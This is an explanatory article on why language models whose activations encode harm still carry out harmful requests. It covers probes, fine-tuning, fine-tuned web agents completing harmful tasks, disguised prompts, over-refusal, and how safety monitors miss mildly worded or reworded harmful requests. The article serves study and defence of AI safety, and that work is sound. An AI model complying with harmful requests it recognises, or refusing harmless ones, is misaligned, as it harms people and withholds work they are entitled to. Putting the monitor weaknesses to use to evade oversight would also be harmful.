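# Why models that internally detect harm still fail to act on it

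## What probes, fine-tuning and refusal are

Developers train the large language models behind chat assistants to refuse, or decline, harmful requests. But a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of harm in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that its neural network computes as it reads. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, can often tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Yet the same model may carry out a request that the probe marks as harmful. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between what a probe can detect in a model and what the model's behaviour reflects.

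In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on harmless examples of ordinary web tasks so that it could operate a browser. They then tested the resulting agent on WebDojo, a set of mock websites they had built, where the harmful tasks include buying illegal goods and posting abuse. After the extra training, the model completed 62% of the harmful tasks, up from 24%, and refused 8%, down from 32%.

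A probe on the agent's activations still reacted to the harm. Scores above zero count as harmful, and the probe averaged +6.14 over the text of the harmful tasks but −4.87 at the last token of the input, just before the reply begins. Hahm and colleagues fit the probe on chat requests because they lacked harmful web tasks, and they warn that this may affect its accuracy. The pattern also appears outside their agent. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that a fixed probe can still separate harmful from harmless prompts even after training on harmful examples.

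### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The network turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that each position carries a running sum of everything the layers have written there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ updates it in two steps:

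$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other positions. In a language model, it can use information only from the current token and those before it. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the value of $h$ at one layer and one position. Elhage and colleagues say this vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that information added to the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it.

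A final matrix converts the last layer's vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks the next token of the reply according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then appends it to the text and runs the network again for the token after that.

Chat software also wraps the user's request in a few fixed formatting tokens, the last of which opens the model's turn. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) read activations at two positions that matter for refusal. The instruction token is the last token of the request and the earliest position where the network can have taken in the whole request. The template token is the last formatting token, and the network generates the first token of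 the reply from that position. The few tokens between them are the same for every request, but the layers can produce different activations at the two positions.

The opening tokens of a reply strongly affect the rest of it. On WebDojo, all of the original Llama model's refusals began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned agent to begin its replies with "I can't", it refused every harmful WebDojo task. But its success rate on a separate set of ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

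### How a probe is fitted

Alain and Bengio introduced the method on image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Training a probe changes the probe's weights but not the model's. Developers have since turned this diagnostic tool into working safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, partly because a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

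For harm, the researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on them, and stores the activation at a chosen layer and position (or the average over several positions). The probe is then a weighted sum plus a constant,

$$z(h) = w^\top h + b,$$

and a positive $z$ marks the request as harmful. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and fitting the probe means finding $w$ and $b$.

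The method that takes the least computation is the difference of class means, which subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. A new request with activation (2.6, 0) projects onto this direction at 2.6. The two means project to 3 and 1, so the probe flags the request because 2.6 is above their midpoint of 2. The second coordinate doesn't affect the result, even though it is 0 for this request and 1 in both class means.

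Logistic regression learns the direction from the individual examples. It converts the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, usually with a penalty on large weights. Alain and Bengio note that this is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

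The two methods can disagree because logistic regression accounts for how the examples scatter around their means. If the means stay the same but the two coordinates rise and fall together within each class (bell-shaped scatter, variance 1, correlation 0.8), logistic regression with plenty of data and no penalty settles on a direction of about (5.6, −4.4). An activation of (2.6, 2) projects to 2.6 under the difference of means, which flags it as before. Logistic regression gives it a harm probability of only about 25%, because a high first coordinate is weaker evidence of harm when the second is also high. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, warn that a threshold for one method can't be used for the other, because logistic-regression scores centre on zero and raw projections onto a difference of means do not.

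### Scoring a detector and scoring a refusal

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scoring every harmful item above every harmless one gives 1. If two harmful requests score 2.6 and 1.8, and two harmless ones score 2.1 and 0.5, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

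A monitor in use needs a threshold, which gives it a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. With the threshold at 2, the probe in this example catches one of the two harmful requests and flags one of the two harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 50%. A probe with a good AUROC can still have a high false-alarm rate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that on an independent set of prompts its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

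Models make the same mistake when they refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure it. The agent forced to open with "I can't" over-refused in this way. To compare a probe with the model it reads, Mishra and colleagues treat refusal as a detector with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. They set the probe's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless requests as the model refuses. Without this kind of matching, a probe could look better than the model just by flagging more requests, harmful or not.

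Counting refusals is imprecise. Many studies search the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) do this too in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, but they also use a separate classifier to judge whether the reply contains harmful content, since a reply without a stock phrase may still be incoherent or harmless.

### Behavioural fine-tuning

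A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower goal. Fine-tuning is behavioural when the goal sets targets only for the model's outputs, not for its activations. Behavioural fine-tuning has three common forms.

The simplest uses demonstrations. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a good reply $y$, and training raises the probability of the reply token by token, maximising

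$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Safety fine-tuning uses harmful requests as the prompts and refusals as the replies. The same procedure produced the web agent, with successful browser actions as the replies.

Reinforcement learning has the model write its own replies and rewards the better ones. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, people compare pairs of replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training then maximises

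$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over replies from the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's replies close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

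Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is preference training without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the objective above has an exact solution in which the reward can be rewritten in terms of the model's own probabilities. The loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ then becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

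with $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function that logistic regression uses. Let $y_w$ be a refusal and $y_l$ a compliant answer to a harmful request. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the answer, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. DPO has no explicit KL term, but the reference model in the formula does the same job.

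All three objectives are functions of the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Training changes activations only as a means of changing those probabilities. This is also true of the KL penalty, because it compares outputs, and two networks can in principle give the same outputs from quite different activations.

Any of the three objectives can be used with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains far fewer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the second method. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so that the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is square with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 for a correction of rank 8. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

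### Three senses of "know"

Saying that the web agent "knew" its tasks were harmful can mean at least three things, none of which implies awareness.

In the weakest sense, harm is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed by picking up something that is only correlated with the property, and that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A probe's failure also proves little, since the information may be there in a form that a linear probe misses.

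The model may also *state* that a request is harmful when asked. Hahm and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each of their WebDojo tasks was risky, and it classed all 70 harmful tasks as unsafe and all 70 harmless ones as safe. This is good evidence that the tasks are labelled correctly, but it is no evidence about the Llama agent, which is a different model.

Finally, the model's later computation may *use* the information. Testing this requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher subtracts from an activation its component along the probe's direction, lets the model continue, and checks whether the output changes. In the two-coordinate example, the subtraction moves (2.6, 0) to (0, 0). If the output changes, the removed information probably mattered, provided the subtraction removed nothing else. The model may still be using another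 copy of the information even if the output stays the same.

When Hahm and colleagues added their probe's direction to the agent's activations, its refusal rate rose from 6% to 96% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 98% on harmless ones. Adding the direction can therefore trigger refusal, but because the agent refused nearly everything, the result can't show that it was using the direction to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

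For any two of these senses, a model can detect harm in one but not the other. A probe may find a harm signal in a model's activations even though the model calls the request harmless when asked, or even though its later layers never use the signal. A model may also label a request harmful when asked about it, but carry it out when instructed to. The question and the instruction are different inputs that the network processes in separate runs, so it need not compute the same things for both.

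## Measurements of models that detect but do not act

### Judging a harmful request and answering it

*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compares how models judge a request with how they respond to it. The study used 500 prompts that disguise a harmful request as an ordinary task. Five chat models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma) received each prompt twice, once with an instruction to judge whether it was harmful and once as a plain request. A GPT model assessed whether the replies to the plain requests were harmful.

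| Model | Judged the prompt harmful | Gave a safe reply | Judged it harmful, but gave a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

The last column is the most informative because it counts individual prompts on which the judgement and the reply conflict. Qwen2.5-72B judged every prompt harmful and still gave a harmful reply to 79% of them. But the test had no harmless prompts, so it did not measure false alarms, and a model that called everything harmful would also score 100% in the first column.

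A prompt alone can get a model to act on the harm it detects. Ding and colleagues propose SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement), which puts instructions before the user's request. These tell the model to check the request's content and structure for harm, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise help. With SAGE, the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered without a stock refusal phrase fell from 67% to 1% across seven kinds of attack. Its score stayed at 93% on school maths and fell from 72% to 71% on a general knowledge test, but such questions rarely sound harmful, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

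The checks sometimes failed without the rule about refusing. When Ding and colleagues removed that rule, the share of Gemma-2-9B's replies without a refusal phrase rose from 0% to 87% on two kinds of disguised prompt. GPT-4o rated those replies as fairly mild, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, so the phrase count probably overstates the failure.

These results concern what a model states, and a probe might show something different. Ding and colleagues also compared final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, projected onto two dimensions. Plain harmful requests and harmless requests formed separate groups. The disguised requests lay closer to the harmless group, and adding the judging instruction moved them back toward the harmful one. So the harm signal may be weak until the prompt asks for a judgement, in which case the model is not overriding a strong signal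 when it answers a disguised request. A probe on the full activations could still find the signal, since two dimensions leave out most of the vector.

### Web agents and the PING prefix

The web agents that Hahm and colleagues trained come closer to showing a gap between activations and behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B as well as Llama. All three completed far more of the harmful web tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer of them. Qwen's refusals rose from 3% to 13%, while the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 14% to 57%. The models also became better at ordinary web tasks, so some of the increase in completed harmful tasks reflects greater skill at using a browser. The loss of refusals is clearer among agents trained to write and run code. Llama's refusal rate fell from 15% to 3%, GLM's from 14% to 1% and Qwen's from 6% to 3%.

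In all three web agents, the probe's average score over the text of the harmful tasks was positive (between 3.5 and 6.1), with high scores on explicit words such as "hacking tools". Its score at the last token was negative (between −4.9 and −8.2). These results call for caution because Hahm and colleagues fitted the probe on activations averaged over a whole prompt, then used it on single tokens. They also give these averages only for harmful tasks. Without the same figures for harmless web tasks, it is hard to know whether a positive average reflects harm or the probe just scores web pages that way.

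Forcing every reply to begin with "I can't" had restored refusals but reduced success on ordinary tasks, so Hahm and colleagues searched for a better opening with a method they call PING (Prefix Injection Guard). GPT-4o writes five candidate sentences, and the researchers test each one at the start of the agent's replies on a few harmful and harmless tasks. They then show GPT-4o the best candidates and ask for five more, repeating this for 20 rounds. The best sentence for the Llama agent was a promise to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones. With it, the agent refused 79% of the harmful tasks not used in the search. Across the three web agents, refusals rose by 68 percentage points on average, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points.

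This is arguably better evidence than the probe scores. The sentence is the same for every task, so if the agent refuses some tasks and completes others, the difference must come from information in the task. But the ordinary tasks came from a different benchmark with different websites, so the agent might have been reacting partly to the website.

Position also mattered. When the researchers ran the same search for a sentence to put at the end of the user's prompt, the agent refused only 14% of harmful tasks. The probe's score at the last token was +2.29 with the opening sentence and −1.67 with the prompt sentence. Wording may explain part of that difference, because the opening sentence ends in "harmful or unethical" and the prompt sentence ends in "safe and benign inquiries".

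### Unused information outside harm

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) made an early comparison of this kind, about truth. It studied Meta's LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) separated true from false answers with over 83% accuracy, while the answers that the model generated were right only 30% of the time. These figures are for different tasks, because the probes labeled answers that someone had already written, while the model had to produce a true one. Shifting activations toward the average for true answers while the model wrote raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, though strong shifts made answers less helpful.

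Scoring the same candidate answers from both activations and output probabilities gives a fairer comparison. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues that did this for factual questions and found a relative gap of 40% between the two scores. The paper's own results are less favourable to probes. When Qwen3-4B wrote out logical conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations.

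Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answers questions that nobody can answer, even though its activations distinguish them from answerable ones. The SelfAware test set has 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, for example about the future or about matters of opinion. A probe at layer 15, reading the activation just before the reply, separates them with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each group). The model declines to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. It also declines 27% of the answerable ones, so its replies don't separate the two groups. The probe scores the unanswerable questions that the model answers slightly further toward "unanswerable" than those it declines. The probe may be partly detecting differences in style, since the answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets and the others did not.

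*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied medical triage, where a model must spot messages that describe a hazard to a patient. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 messages, 144 of which contained a hazard. A probe separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues call the difference between the two figures a gap of 53 percentage points.

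Several details shrink the gap between what the probe detected and what the model flagged. The study counted flags by searching replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed replies that told staff to contact the patient's provider. A better search raised the measured share of hazards flagged to 73%. The probe's task was also easy. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, before the network had done much processing. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the 200 messages that a physician wrote for the study, and only 12 were in the 200 real messages. A detector that could only tell the physician's messages from real ones would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

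Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's activations. Their most successful attempt added a direction that separates flagged hazards from missed ones. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had flagged. Their comparison covers only hazard cases, so it doesn't measure whether steering also caused false alarms.

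### Larger and newer models

The gap doesn't change consistently with model size. In tests by Ding and colleagues, it more than doubled from the smaller Llama model to the larger one and stayed level for Qwen. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a grammar test in which a probe on Qwen3-14B always identified who does what in a sentence. The model itself was right 96% of the time on sentences like "Ann persuaded Ben to leave", where Ben leaves, but 58% of the time on sentences like "Ann promised Ben to leave", where Ann leaves. Larger models in the same family closed that gap no better than smaller ones.

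Llama-3.1-70B is the largest of these models with a probe measurement. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), one probe predicted whether the model needed a tool, such as a calculator, and another predicted whether it would call one. Both worked, but near the output their directions were almost at right angles. Moving an activation along one direction would therefore hardly change the other probe's score.

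*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted one another. Among Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, replies that acknowledged the contradiction were more likely to be dangerous than replies that didn't. The paper's evidence about activations is weak because its best probe predicted danger with an accuracy of only 0.645.

Outside researchers can't fit probes to closed models, so they compare two kinds of output. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models either to judge whether single items were acceptable or to list the acceptable items. On one of the simpler tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging, but 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, at listing. On code, both models had a large gap between their judging and listing scores.

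*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of all cases, depending on the model, the reasoning text named the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. The most cautious models did this most often because they held back from committing to a treatment. A model that names a danger in its reasoning and then proceeds makes the opposite mistake.

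### Why the raw comparison can mislead

A probe learns from labelled examples and gets a threshold fitted to the task, while the model usually gets neither. Villuri and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a probe reached an AUROC of 0.964.

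Most of that information was also in the model's output scores. Subtracting the score of the token "NO" from that of "YES" gave an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always said yes. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, a value fitted on other problems, raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

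In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores. A small gap remained, since the probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong.

Comparing a graded score with a yes-or-no reply causes another problem. An AUROC summarises a probe's performance over every threshold, while a model's replies give one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. The 53-point gap in triage subtracts a hit rate from an AUROC. To put both in the same unit, treat each reply as a score of 1 or 0. Let $s$ be the share of hazards that the model flags and $q$ the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone. A random hazard then outscores a random harmless message with probability $sq$, and the two tie with probability $s(1-q)+(1-s)q$. Counting a tie as half gives

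$$\text{AUROC} = sq + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(1-q)+(1-s)q\right] = \frac{s+q}{2}.$$

With the original phrase search, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 45.1% of hazards and did not flag 84.4% of harmless messages, so its replies have an AUROC of 0.648. The gap between the replies and the probe is then 33 points instead of 53. The same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.485 for Llama's replies to the SelfAware questions, which is about chance, so the gap for Llama stays large.

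Setting the probe's threshold so that the probe has the same false-alarm rate as the model makes the comparison fairer still. Mishra and colleagues did this for harm on 15 models and found that the probes worked no better than the models' own refusals.

Researchers also often score probes on easier prompts than the ones models get wrong. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate on 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from mild to blunt. In the mildest wording, the probe caught 67% of the requests that the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. In the bluntest, it caught 95% of the refused requests and 58% of the answered ones. A score from blunt requests therefore overstates how well a probe would detect the milder requests that models answer.

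### Which findings show a gap about harm

Those last figures still show a gap, since a probe that rarely reacts to harmless requests flagged between 21% and 58% of the harmful requests that the model answered. *SafeDepth* (2026) counted such cases directly and found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored as harmful at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. Both results compare the probe and the reply on the same requests, so they are the most direct evidence that a model can represent harm without acting on it.

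The web agent results suggest the same conclusion, but they are less certain because the probe came from chat data. SAGE also concerns harm, but it shows a gap between a model's stated judgement and its reply. The disguised requests in SAGE may also have left only a weak signal in the activations.

The results on unanswerable questions, logic, grammar and tool use show only that a model can fail to use information that a probe can decode. The triage results belong in the same group. They involve danger, but the model's task was to report hazards, and missing a hazard is a different failure from carrying out a harmful request.

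## What a harm probe reads

A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones shows that the model's activations differ between the two groups, but not why. The probe may be detecting surface wording, such as the word "bomb" or a phrase common in one dataset, which a program that only counts words could also detect. It may be detecting how likely the model is to refuse, since activations can reflect this before the reply begins. Or it may be detecting a judgement of harm that the network forms by combining topic, purpose and context, and that the words alone don't reveal.

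The size of the knowing-doing gap depends on what the probe's signal tracks. If it only tracks alarming words, it is weak evidence of whether the model can recognise harm. If it tracks the plan to refuse, it will be low whenever the model is fully willing to comply, so it can't reveal many cases where the model recognises harm and ignores it.

### Surface wording

The harmful and harmless datasets that researchers use to train harm probes often differ in more than harm. A common pair is AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that uses only the final punctuation mark therefore separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99.

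In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes learn from data of this kind by training them on last-layer activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29% on one set and 42% on another, and a probe on Gemma-3-27B labelled every prompt in HarmBench, a standard harmful set, as harmless. These figures may overstate the loss, because accuracy depends on a threshold from the training data, and a probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones after all its scores have shifted.

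Wang and colleagues tested probes on prompts in which GPT-4o had replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets. They also found that the probes responded to trigger words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest requests, such as one about how to kill a Python process. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on data similar to its training data.

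The rephrasing result is weaker than it looks, since similar probes also tended to call unfamiliar prompts harmless when they were harmful. And the training data gave the probes no reason to learn anything subtler than phrasing, which already separated the two classes. So the experiments show what a probe learns from easy data, but leave open what else the activations contain. When Wang and colleagues simply asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of every dataset tested, including HarmBench. (They did not put the cleaned prompts to the models.)

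More specific labels don't solve the problem by themselves. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained 55 probes for separate categories of harm, with ten harmful prompts for each. The highest-scoring words included "say", "top" and "stopped".

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) presents a harder test, made up of 450 pairs of similarly phrased requests. In each pair, one request is for harmful help and the other is for legitimate work on the same subject. Schwarz's probes, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. With the thresholds used for the ordinary data, they flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests in those 70 pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

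Word-count classifiers with the same training data fell even further, from at least 0.976 to between 0.535 and 0.567. The activations therefore held some information that word counts missed, but not enough for a usable monitor. Activation classifiers trained on the pairs themselves reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a word-count classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, so even carefully matched pairs contain telltale words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also found that probes "only partly" read more than words. Its probes clearly beat word-based classification on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set.

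The wording of a harmful request affects both whether a model refuses it and how strongly the model's activations signal harm. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of 647 harmful requests in their mildest wording but 12 in their bluntest. The researchers also measured its activations along a harm direction at the instruction token, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless requests. Across the three levels of bluntness, refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9 and answered ones 1.2 to 1.5. For the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a milder form, the signal was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the milder form. So when the model answers a mildly worded harmful request, it often has only a weak harm signal to act on.

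### Separating judgement from plan

The most thorough attempt to tell the three explanations apart is the study by Mishra and colleagues. They treat the score that a monitor computes from model $m$ on prompt $x$ as a mixture:

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $J_m$ is the judgement, which combines features of the request that bear on harm, and $P_m$ is the plan, which rises with the model's probability of refusing. The weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ measure how much each contributes to the score, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Nobody can recover the weights from the scores alone, because the plan depends on many of the same features as the judgement. Mishra and colleagues instead worked out what each explanation predicts. They split the judgement into one that the wording supports and one that goes beyond the text.

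| Test | Surface wording | Plan to refuse | Judgement beyond the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score follow this model's own refusals where models disagree? | No | Yes | No |
| How does it compare with classifiers that see only the text? | Ties | No prediction | Better |
| How does it compare with the model's refusals at the same false-alarm rate? | Ties or worse | Can be better | Better |
| What do more examples with harm labels do? | Help, up to the level of text classifiers | Hurt | Help |

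The tests covered 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2, and used 38 "readers", the paper's term for any method that turns activations into a harm score. Half of the readers use the instruction token and half use the template token. Some are linear probes or small neural networks. Others are versions of Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025. It measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Four readers at each token use directions meant to capture refusal.

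For comparison, the researchers trained text classifiers on the same examples. One used counts of words and word pairs, and others used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning and are produced by a separate, much smaller language model.

The main test set has 2,248 prompts, reworded to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful. Of the harmful requests, 662 have changes such as slang or misspellings, 750 are framed with a persuasive justification, and 300 are in a disguise. Of the harmless requests, 300 are in the same kind of disguise and 236 have a violent or criminal-sounding word or two added.

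### The disagreement statistic

Models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a score that tracks harm will usually track refusal as well. Mishra and colleagues get around this by looking at prompts on which two models disagree. Take the prompts that exactly one of models $A$ and $B$ refuses. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of $A$'s score as a predictor of $A$'s own refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for $B$. The statistic is

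$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose each prompt gets the same score from both models. The prompts that $A$ answered are exactly the ones that $B$ refused, so $\pi_{AB}$ is the probability that a random prompt from $A$'s refusals outscores a random prompt from $B$'s, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the probability that the prompt from $B$'s refusals scores higher. The two add up to 1 and $\Pi$ is zero, however well the shared score detects harm.

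For example, suppose $A$ refuses two prompts with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and $B$ refuses two others with scores 0.6 and 0.2. $A$'s refusals score higher than $B$'s in three of the four pairs, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75 and $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25. If $B$ had its own scores, and those scores ranked $B$'s refusals higher in three of the four pairs, both values would be 0.75 and $\Pi$ would be 0.5.

So a score that follows each model's own plan should give a positive $\Pi$. The reference score, each model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word, gave a $\Pi$ of 0.49 on the reworded prompts. This is below 1 partly because the refusal labels are noisy.

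At the instruction token, all 19 readers had a $\Pi$ between 0.05 and 0.15, even the four meant to capture refusal. At the template token, those four reached 0.44 to 0.48 and Latent Guard reached 0.42. In the first 40% of the network's layers, the template token is about as independent of the refusal decision as the instruction token, but in later layers it increasingly follows that decision.

For example, one harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it as harmful at the instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the template token, consistent with that refusal.

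A low $\Pi$ rules out a score that mostly reflects the individual model's decision. The score could still partly depend on the plan, because any tendency to refuse that all the models share would also cancel out.

### Detection at the same false-alarm rate

On held-out prompts from the training sources, the monitors that read activations had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at both positions. Classifiers using word counts reached 0.96 to 0.98, so this test hardly distinguishes between the explanations, but the reworded prompts do. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The table compares the detectors at the model's own false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. The probe, the small networks, the word counts and the embedding classifiers each had 2,000 training examples per class, while Latent Guard had 100. Llama Guard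 3 is a separately trained safety classifier from Meta.

| Detector (medians over 15 models) | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network, instruction token | 0.81 | 36.0% |
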